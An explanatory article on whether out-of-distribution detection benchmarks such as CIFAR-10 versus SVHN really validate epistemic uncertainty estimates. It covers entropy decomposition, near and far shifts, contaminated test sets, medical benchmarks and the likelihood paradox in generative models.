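# Do out-of-distribution detection benchmarks validate epistemic uncertainty estimates?

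## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how did separating two datasets become a test of it?

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty about a prediction that exists because the model has learned too little about the case. Another part exists because the outcome itself is random or ambiguous, and it would remain even for a perfect model. If a diagnostic system is unsure because its training data contained few similar patients, a hospital can send the case to a doctor or collect more data, but more data of the same kind will not help if the disease progresses at random.

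A proposed measure of a neural network's epistemic uncertainty, its lack of knowledge about a given image, is hard to check because there is no known true value to compare it with. Researchers usually test such a measure indirectly, by training an image classifier on one dataset and checking whether the measure is higher on images from an unrelated dataset. It is disputed whether passing this test shows that the measure really measures epistemic uncertainty.

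### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty can be removed by learning more, while *aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with two questions. Will a coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili would put 50% on each answer to both questions. A dictionary removes the uncertainty about the word, which means head, but nothing removes the uncertainty about the coin. *Total* uncertainty is the two kinds together. A single probability can hide the difference between them. For example, a weather forecaster may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% based on so little data that the estimate itself is doubtful.

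The term "epistemic uncertainty" is older than deep learning. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to risk analysis and reliability engineering. Senge and colleagues brought it into machine learning in 2014, and Kendall and Gal applied it to neural networks for computer vision in 2017. Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would reduce, though others criticize this definition.

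### Splitting the entropy

A classifier turns an input into a probability for each class. The common measure of how undecided those probabilities are is their entropy:

H(p) = − Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes c

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. In a two-class problem, such as the radio galaxy classification in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), the maximum is ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

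One set of probabilities cannot reveal why it is undecided. The standard remedy is to consider several models that all fit the training data acceptably and to compare their predictions on the same input. Let p₁ to p_M be the predictions of M such models, and let p̄ be their average. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models represents aleatoric uncertainty, since it measures how uncertain each model's prediction is on its own. The remainder, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) is an early source for this split in neural networks, and mutual information has become the most common epistemic measure.

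Consider an ensemble of two models and a problem with two classes.

| Prediction of model 1 | Prediction of model 2 | Total entropy | Average model entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in the first three rows, so the total uncertainty is the same. In the first row, both models predict 50/50, and all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. In the second row, each model is certain but they contradict each other, so all of it counts as epistemic. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. Learning which model is right would settle the label in the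 second row but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the first, where the models are identical.

The last row shows a limit of mutual information. It measures only disagreement among the models, so it is zero if they all make the same mistake with the same confidence.

### Where the plausible models come from

Bayesian inference defines the set of plausible models exactly. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the network's weights before any data, and updates it on the training data to get the posterior. Predictions are averages over the posterior, and their mutual information follows from the formula above. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates and the mutual information goes to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that nobody can compute the posterior except for the simplest networks, so practitioners use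 substitutes.

The substitute that takes the least compute is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016. Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it running after training and passes the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate.

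A deep ensemble takes more computing. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks independently (five by default) and average their predicted probabilities. Each network starts from its own random weights and goes through the whole training set in its own random order. Statisticians often train each member of an ensemble on a random resample of the data instead, but this made results worse in their experiments; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They present the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks, though later authors have interpreted it as Bayesian.

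The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and fits a bell curve around its weights. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change would worsen the fit to the training data, and wide elsewhere. Each set of weights drawn from it is a plausible model. Many users apply the approximation only to the last layer, which requires no retraining.

Each substitute samples only some of the models that fit the data. In a small two-dimensional classification problem, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, found that the members of a deep ensemble, and the sampled networks of Monte Carlo dropout, all learned nearly the same boundary. The models agreed confidently in regions with no training data, where many other boundaries would have fitted just as well. The researchers attribute this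 to practices such as penalising large weights, which keep the sampled models close together. They also found that the competing methods look almost alike on held-out data from the training distribution, so tests there miss the problem, which is a good reason to test on unfamiliar inputs.

### The protocol, step by step

An ideal test would compare an estimate with the true amount of epistemic uncertainty. One candidate for the true amount is regret, the expected loss of the model's prediction at an input minus that of the best possible prediction there. For a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected regret under the posterior when the loss is logarithmic. Computing the actual regret requires the true label probabilities, but an ordinary dataset has only one label per image. Paplhám and colleagues give this as the reason the literature relies on surrogate tasks. When the target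 is epistemic uncertainty, the most common surrogate is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of distinguishing inputs like the training data from inputs of another origin.

The version that recurs most in small-image research goes as follows.

1. Train a classifier, or an ensemble of them, on the training images of CIFAR-10. These are 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
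2. Compute the uncertainty score, for instance mutual information, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that played no part in training.
3. Compute the same score on images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. They have the same size and format, but none of the ten classes applies to them, and the network has to spread its probability over aeroplane, cat, truck and the rest all the same.
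4. Report how well the score separates the two groups, usually as the AUROC.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of foreign images above each score threshold against the share of familiar images above it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

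Suppose four CIFAR-10 test images have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and three SVHN images have 0.08, 0.25 and 0.40. That makes twelve pairs. The SVHN image at 0.08 outscores two of the CIFAR-10 images, the one at 0.25 outscores three, and the one at 0.40 outscores all four. Nine pairs out of twelve are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all seven by a hundred, or changing the 0.40 to 0.31, leaves it at 0.75. It therefore doesn't show whether 0.25 nats was the right amount of uncertainty for that house number or a tenth of the right amount.

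For example, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods that output a credal set, meaning a set of class distributions that are plausible given the evidence. It uses the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest as the epistemic score. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10, the training data, from SVHN ranged from 0.892 for a credal Bayesian network to 0.980 for the paper's own method. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 much more closely, the range was 0.859 to 0.931.

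### From a detection task to a test of epistemic uncertainty

The protocol has two parents, which appeared within a few months of each other, and neither used it in quite this way.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) wanted to detect when classifiers fail silently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with the practice of reusing existing datasets as the out-of-distribution data. Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC as a metric because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Their score was simple: they took the highest class probability from one ordinary network and treated a low value as a sign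 that the input was out-of-distribution. On a CIFAR-10 network, this score separated test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and from random noise with an AUROC of 97%.

They aimed to detect unfamiliar inputs, made no claim about the model's lack of knowledge, and warned against taking the probabilities at face value. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a degree of belief. The AUROC for telling digits from noise was nevertheless 90%, because confidence on real digits was even higher.

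Because the "ground truth" for uncertainty is usually unavailable, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed testing whether a network "knows what it knows" by running it on a completely different dataset. Its uncertainty should be high there because the inputs lie far from the training data. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, and they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the direction that later became standard. As they added networks to the ensemble, entropy on the unseen classes rose much faster than it did with Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed confident on some of the unfamiliar images. They reported histograms of entropy but no AUROC. Entropy measures total uncertainty, so the results did not isolate the epistemic part.

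Later researchers combined the metric from the detection paper, the rationale from the ensemble paper, and a specifically epistemic score such as mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Smith and Gal (2018) for the use of the entropy split in OOD detection, and they list CIFAR-10 against SVHN among the common dataset pairs. De Mathelin and colleagues also supported their method with results on an OOD detection benchmark, where it ranked in the top three in every configuration against more than thirty competitors.

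The practice remains common in 2026. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) reports the AUROC for "OOD detection using epistemic uncertainty" with CIFAR-10 models against SVHN and other datasets, averaged over ten runs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), whose Python package *probly* collects and benchmarks uncertainty methods, describe OOD detection as "most commonly used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty". They justify this by calling an input from a distribution the predictor has never seen "the prototypical case of ignorance". Their main experiment applies the same test to larger images, with ImageNet photographs as the training data and pictures of species and textures as the far OOD sets. Evidential networks, which estimate uncertainty in a single pass, were among the worst performers, and Hofman, Damke and colleagues count this as further evidence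 for critics who doubt that such networks represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) derive a credal set by distorting the outputs of one trained network. They test how well it separates CIFAR-10 from several other datasets because they consider strong performance "an indication of a good epistemic uncertainty representation". Their baselines scored slightly higher but required training up to about ten networks.

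### The argument behind the benchmark

Written out, the inference from the benchmark to the quality of the estimate runs like this.

1. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty is high where the model lacks knowledge and low where it has knowledge.
2. A model trained on CIFAR-10 lacks knowledge about SVHN images and has knowledge about held-out CIFAR-10 images.
3. The score under test is higher on SVHN images than on held-out CIFAR-10 images.
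4. Therefore the score is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The conclusion in step 4 does not follow. Premises 1 and 2 imply that a good estimate will separate the datasets, which makes separation a necessary condition, but step 4 treats it as sufficient. A program that looks for digits in the picture would satisfy premise 3 almost perfectly, yet it would contain no information about the classifier. If premises 1 and 2 hold, it follows that a score that fails to separate the datasets is not a good estimate. The verdict on evidential networks has this form, so it is better justified than most of the favorable conclusions drawn from the benchmark.

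Few users would defend step 4 as a proof, and "indication" and "proxy" are weaker words. On the weaker reading, a high AUROC makes it more likely that the estimate is good. This is sound, but how much more likely depends on how often a poor estimate would reach the same AUROC, which the benchmark itself does not show. A high AUROC is strong evidence if poor estimates nearly always fall short of it, but weak evidence if they often reach it.

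Published comparisons also rely on an assumption stronger than any of the four steps, that a method with an AUROC of 0.98 estimates epistemic uncertainty better than one with 0.92. This holds only if the ideal estimate separates the datasets better than any other score. Premise 1 doesn't guarantee this, because some familiar images are hard to classify and some foreign ones are easy. In the digits-and-letters experiment of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. Assigning that letter more uncertainty than every awkwardly written 7 would raise the AUROC, but it is far from obvious that a better estimate would do so.

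Some researchers who use the test also have doubts about it. Löhr and colleagues describe their evaluation as standard but say it "deserves a caveat". They cite the objection that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian and ensemble methods concerns an input's label, whereas the benchmark tests whether a method can tell which dataset the input came from. They do not claim to resolve this objection, but they defend the evaluation on the grounds that their method, unlike an ensemble, compares each new input directly with the training data.

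## What counts as out of distribution, and how do near and far shifts differ?

The case for the benchmark depends on its second premise, that a model trained on CIFAR-10 lacks knowledge about SVHN images. The premise seems true for that pair of datasets. But researchers also call blurred photographs, drawings, unfamiliar animals and random noise "out-of-distribution", and a model may know a good deal about some of these.

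### Different from what?

Taken literally, "out of distribution" (OOD) describes any input drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution, which is a very weak condition. If 10% of the training photographs show cats and 11% of a new collection from the same source do, the distributions differ, but the model's epistemic uncertainty about any given photograph does not change.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They instead distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Common test sets for a classifier trained on ImageNet can illustrate these types. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs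 in 1,000 classes.

| Type | Example | Contents | Is the right answer among the 1,000 classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions | Yes |
| Related | ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs of the same classes | Yes |
| Complement | ImageNet-OOD | Photographs from 637 other classes | No |
| Synthetic | The "unit-tests" of the NINCO dataset | Artificial images that do not resemble photographs | No |

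Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) benchmarked about 40 detection methods on shared test sets in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in earlier work and proposed a stricter one. Under this definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. The distributions are over pairs of an image and its label, so car pictures are OOD for a dataset of animals, where the label "car" never occurs.

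Taken literally, this definition would also make a set of heavily blurred dog photographs OOD if no training photograph were that blurred. In practice, however, an image's label determines whether it counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat blurred dogs as in-distribution because they are still dogs.

### New classes and new appearances

A *covariate* shift, such as blurring a photograph of a cat, changes how the inputs look but not their correct labels. P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same, where x is the image and y its class. A *semantic* shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of showing an aeroplane to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

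The blurred picture of a cat has a correct label, so a model's regret relative to the best possible predictor is well defined. If the model has learned to see through blur, its regret is close to zero and its epistemic uncertainty should be as low as on a sharp photograph. If it hasn't, its epistemic uncertainty should be high. If the blur is so heavy that no one could tell a cat from a dog, even the best predictor would be uncertain, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. A benchmark is therefore wrong for some models if it treats either high or low epistemic uncertainty as correct for every blurred image.

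For the aeroplane, neither "cat" nor "dog" is right, and neither is any split of the probability between them. Regret is undefined because there is no best possible prediction to compare against. Most people would still want the classifier to signal that it has no basis for an answer rather than confidently predict "dog", but there is no correct amount of epistemic uncertainty that would favour 0.2 nats over 0.6. The benchmark relies mostly on cases like this, where uncertainty should be higher but has no true value.

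The reliance on new classes is partly deliberate. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, objected to the habit of treating any other dataset as OOD and argued that the differences of practical interest are semantic. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, listed five types of shift and complained that existing research mainly covered one of them, novel classes.

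The line between the two shifts also depends on what the model has learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class according to the label list, but for this model it is an animal of unfamiliar appearance.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. In the "full-spectrum" version of their benchmark, corrupted, restyled and recollected images of known classes count as in-distribution, and a detector should flag only new classes. On ImageNet, this change lowered the AUROC of the simplest score, Hendrycks and Gimpel's highest class probability (MSP in the tables below), from 0.760 to 0.608 on new classes that are hard to detect. Most other methods also lost more than 0.10.

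Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog novel. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% on the ordinary test images to 54% on the enlarged set, so some of the extra uncertainty was justified. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would also have a lower AUROC in this test, because it would be high on the known classes that the model can no longer recognise.

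### Near and far

Researchers also grade OOD data by distance. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD sets as those with only a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets as those that also look obviously different. In version 1.5, the near sets for a CIFAR-10 model are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 contains other objects, such as bottles and apples, but its pictures come from the same source collection as CIFAR-10's, so the two sets look alike. The far sets are SVHN, the handwritten digits of MNIST, a set of textures and a set of scenes. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the same split as current practice.

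Near sets are usually harder because a classifier may not learn the features that separate them from its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A common detection score, the Mahalanobis distance from the features of the training classes, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

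The following 2023 figures come from OpenOOD v1.5. The classifier is ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Each AUROC is an average over the datasets in its group.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP: highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KNN: distance to similar training images | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
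| ViM: internal features and class scores combined | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH: class scores after pruning the features | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| MDSEns: Mahalanobis distance in several layers | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.497 | 0.675 |

The gap between near and far scores is modest on CIFAR-10 and large on ImageNet, but the ImageNet gap is partly a result of how the groups were chosen. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other classes are semantically close to ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes, so they put the datasets on which detectors did poorly in the near group. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for existing methods", whatever the reason. When the training set is CIFAR-100, where the grouping is based on content, the order can even flip. MSP scored 0.803 on the near sets and 0.778 on the far ones.

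More recent small-image results, such as those of Löhr and colleagues, keep the usual order, with CIFAR-100 harder to separate from CIFAR-10 than SVHN.

Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large vision network that Meta pretrained without labels, by fitting a simple ImageNet classifier on its features. It beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture in every detection setting. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, did much better on far sets when used without ImageNet training, but its results on near sets were mixed.

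For pretrained models, the meaning of "out of distribution" is no longer obvious, because the pretraining data may include the supposedly foreign classes. *MLSN 3 NeurIPS safety paper roundup*, an issue of a newsletter on machine learning safety, reports that earlier papers had claimed transformers detect OOD images better than convolutional networks, but the test anomalies turned out to resemble examples from the transformers' pretraining. Such high scores may reflect knowledge of the foreign classes rather than an ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

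### Separating datasets without knowing the classes

SVHN images are close-ups of digits, often with a few flat colours, while CIFAR-10 photographs tend to have more edges and more varied backgrounds. Adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels would therefore give many SVHN images a low total and many CIFAR-10 images a high one. Scores based on colour range or MNIST's uniform black background could separate datasets in the same way, and none of these scores uses a classifier or any information about classes.

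A neural network can pick up such cues without anyone intending it. Its early layers respond to edges and colours, and unusually weak responses there can carry through to the final features. (Smoothness also misleads generative models, which often rate SVHN images as more likely than their own training data.)

Yang and colleagues tested this by applying seven standard detection scores to five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every score should perform at chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The scores did perform at chance on ImageNet-OOD, the team's own dataset. But they reliably rated severely blurred ImageNet photographs as out of distribution, with AUROCs above 0.5, and rated photographs with added noise as more in-distribution than the originals, because the scores were responding only to how smooth the images were.

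This doesn't prove that trained networks detect far shifts the same way, though other experiments in the paper point in that direction. In one, Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, with ImageNet-OOD, which shows new classes in ordinary photographs. When they matched subsets of the two by visual distance from the training images, the newer scores detected the change of style more easily than the change of class. When they compared the two sets directly, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.359 across 13 networks, meaning that in about 64% of pairs it scored the restyled known class as more out of distribution than the unknown class. MSP was close to chance, at 0.480.

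They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it, though its confidence fell from nearly 100% to 98%. ViM rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, and the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%. One picture is weak evidence, but it shows that a score can change a lot while the correct label and the prediction stay the same.

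Low-level cues also exaggerated the progress of detection methods. On OpenImage-O, a set of out-of-distribution photographs from another source, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 percentage points of AUROC and a version of ASH beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same collection process as ImageNet, ViM had no advantage over MSP and ASH scored 0.3 points below it. No method beat MSP there by a full point.

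Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular older test sets, resized versions of a scene dataset and of Tiny ImageNet, because their images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

Good results on far sets are therefore weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, because a score that responds to image smoothness will pass even if it doesn't track that uncertainty. Near sets from the same source as the training data remove much of this shortcut, so the CIFAR-100 result is more informative than the SVHN result, although papers often give the two equal weight.

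### Known classes hidden in the foreign sets

Many images in near sets aren't out of distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
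| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with hayfields in Places and the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases the overlap is incidental, as when a picture labelled "sky" contains a plane.

This contamination caps the score any method can reach. If 41.6% of the "foreign" images are really familiar, a perfect detector ranks the truly foreign images above every in-distribution image, but ranks the mislabelled ones above an in-distribution image only half the time. Its AUROC is therefore 0.584 + 0.5 × 0.416, or about 0.79.

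Contamination can also penalise the better model. One photograph shows a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges with confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect a foreign image. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct detection. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the share of foreign images wrongly accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

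To replace these sets, the researchers built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and excluded any that contained a known object. A model should arguably be somewhat unsure about the flying fox with oranges, since it has never seen the main subject, but NINCO leaves out such pictures and so doesn't test this. The researchers also added synthetic unit tests, which surprisingly many detectors failed, particularly methods that did well on natural images.

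Yang and colleagues point out that NINCO draws on several image sources, which can introduce hidden covariate shifts. They instead built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes come. They removed the known classes and all broader and narrower terms for them, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed every living thing, because the category tree handles these inconsistently and doesn't, for example, list "herbivore" as a parent of "cattle". They then spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by sight, which excluded the viola because it looks like a violin. The final dataset has 31,807 images.

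Contaminated sets are still in use. The ImageNet benchmark of Hofman and colleagues pairs NINCO with SSB-hard as its near sets, following OpenOOD v1.5.

### A graded medical benchmark

It is hard to change one thing at a time in natural images, but easier in medical data, where records identify the scanner, stain or organ. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 medical datasets to build three benchmarks with graded shifts, and tests 24 detection methods on them.

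One benchmark uses three medical image classifiers. The first detects dividing cells in tumour tissue. Its mildest shift is a different scanner, its near sets contain other tumour types, some from dogs, and its far sets contain cervical cells and breast samples prepared with other stains. The second identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its mild shift is smoke, its near sets contain other instruments, and its far sets show bowel polyps and eye operations. The third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people, and its far sets are heart and abdominal scans.

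CT scans of the same brains have the same labels as the MRI scans used in training, so strictly they are only a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues still put them in the near-OOD group because the classifier couldn't be expected to work on them. Grouping inputs by whether the model can be relied on for them is much closer to epistemic uncertainty than grouping them by label.

They also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about mild shifts. They argue that detecting a new scanner can be more useful than ignoring it, because hospitals often have too little data to train a classifier that works on every scanner. The table gives the AUROCs of the best method overall and of the simplest score.

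| Training images | Score | Changed appearance | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | MDSEns | 0.992 | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| | MSP | 0.534 | 0.559 | 0.809 |
| Gallbladder surgery | MDSEns | 0.651 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| | MSP | 0.320 | 0.502 | 0.325 |
| Brain scans | MDSEns | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| | MSP | 0.370 | 0.535 | 0.785 |

Gutbrod and colleagues call the strong results of MDSEns potentially misleading. Unlike its competitors, MDSEns uses the network's early layers, where changes of colour and edges show up. It separated tumour cells almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all changed, but its performance dropped sharply when only the tumour type changed and the scanner and laboratory stayed the same. It also needs examples of OOD data to set the weights of its layers. MDSEns had already performed at chance on ImageNet's near sets in OpenOOD v1.5.

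MSP also did badly because the classifier could be more confident on unfamiliar videos than on familiar ones. In the surgical benchmark, its average confidence was 79% when it identified a grasper in the kind of video it was trained on, but 94% when it wrongly reported a grasper in videos of robotic surgery on pigs. Monte Carlo dropout, the only one of the 24 methods that samples several plausible networks, did no better, with an average AUROC of 0.530 on the near sets against 0.532 for MSP.

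## Why do generative models find foreign data more likely than their own?

The detectors in the medical benchmark took their scores from classifiers, which learn only enough about images to tell the classes apart. A more direct method, suggested by Christopher Bishop in 1994, fits a probability density p(x) to the training images without using labels and flags any input where the density is low. Where p(x) is low, the classifier saw few examples and has little basis for an answer, which sounds much like epistemic uncertainty.

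### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with three kinds of generative model. A normalizing flow converts an image into an equally long list of numbers that should look like Gaussian noise. The image's density is the Gaussian density of those numbers times the factor by which the network stretches space around the image. A PixelCNN predicts the pixels one at a time and multiplies their probabilities. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and gives only a lower bound on the image's likelihood.

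The usual unit for such likelihoods is bits per dimension, the average number of bits that a code based on the model needs for each value in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. These are the results for Glow, a normalizing flow:

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
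| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three per pixel), so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. The PixelCNN and the autoencoder also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow.

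A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher density to the house numbers in SVHN, but a flow trained on SVHN did not favour CIFAR-10. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) measured both directions as AUROCs, with low density as the sign of a foreign input. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.063 on SVHN, so the SVHN image had the higher density in about 94% of pairs made of one image from each dataset. The flow trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.987 on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, gave 0.064 and 0.996.

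The same pattern occurs outside images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that a generative model of brain recordings gave smoothed recordings higher likelihoods than real ones, and gave the most heavily smoothed the highest.

Nalisnick and colleagues also averaged the likelihoods of a deep ensemble of five flows, but the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 stayed nearly the same.

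### A perfect model can do the same

It is tempting to blame poor training, but the effect can appear when the density is exactly right. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a simple example. Let the training data come from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the model has learned this density perfectly:

ln p(x) = − ½ ln 2π − x²/2

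Foreign data drawn from N(0, 0.01) cluster tightly around zero. The average of x² is 0.01 for these data and 1 for the training distribution, N(0, 1), so a perfect model of the training distribution gives the foreign data a higher expected log density, by (1 − 0.01)/2 = 0.495 nats per dimension. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the difference is about 1,520 nats. The flow's gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was about 2,290 nats, so even a perfect model of a very simple distribution can produce an effect of similar size.

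Nalisnick and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way. SVHN and CIFAR-10 pixels have similar averages, but SVHN pixels vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a flow that stretches space equally everywhere, their approximate calculation gives SVHN a higher likelihood whatever the network's weights. To test this explanation, they moved the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose.

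An identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem gives the general rule. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on it. Let P be the training distribution, Q the foreign one and p the model. Then

E_P[ln p(x)] − E_Q[ln p(x)] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is the advantage, which must be positive for density detection to work. KL(Q‖p) measures how badly the model describes the foreign data, and KL(P‖p) is zero for a perfect model. H is the entropy of the inputs themselves, which is large when they are varied and is distinct from the entropy of class probabilities. In the Gaussian example the terms are 1.808 − 0 − 2.303 = −0.495. The model describes the foreign data badly but still gives them higher density because they are much less varied.

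### The best detector depends on the foreign data

Density can also be a suboptimal detector when foreign data do tend to have lower density than training data. Li and colleagues consider training data from N(0, 1) and foreign data from N(2, 1). Flagging points with low true density means flagging values far from zero on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Flagging only large values of x gives about 0.921, because it avoids false alarms on the negative side, where foreign data are scarce.

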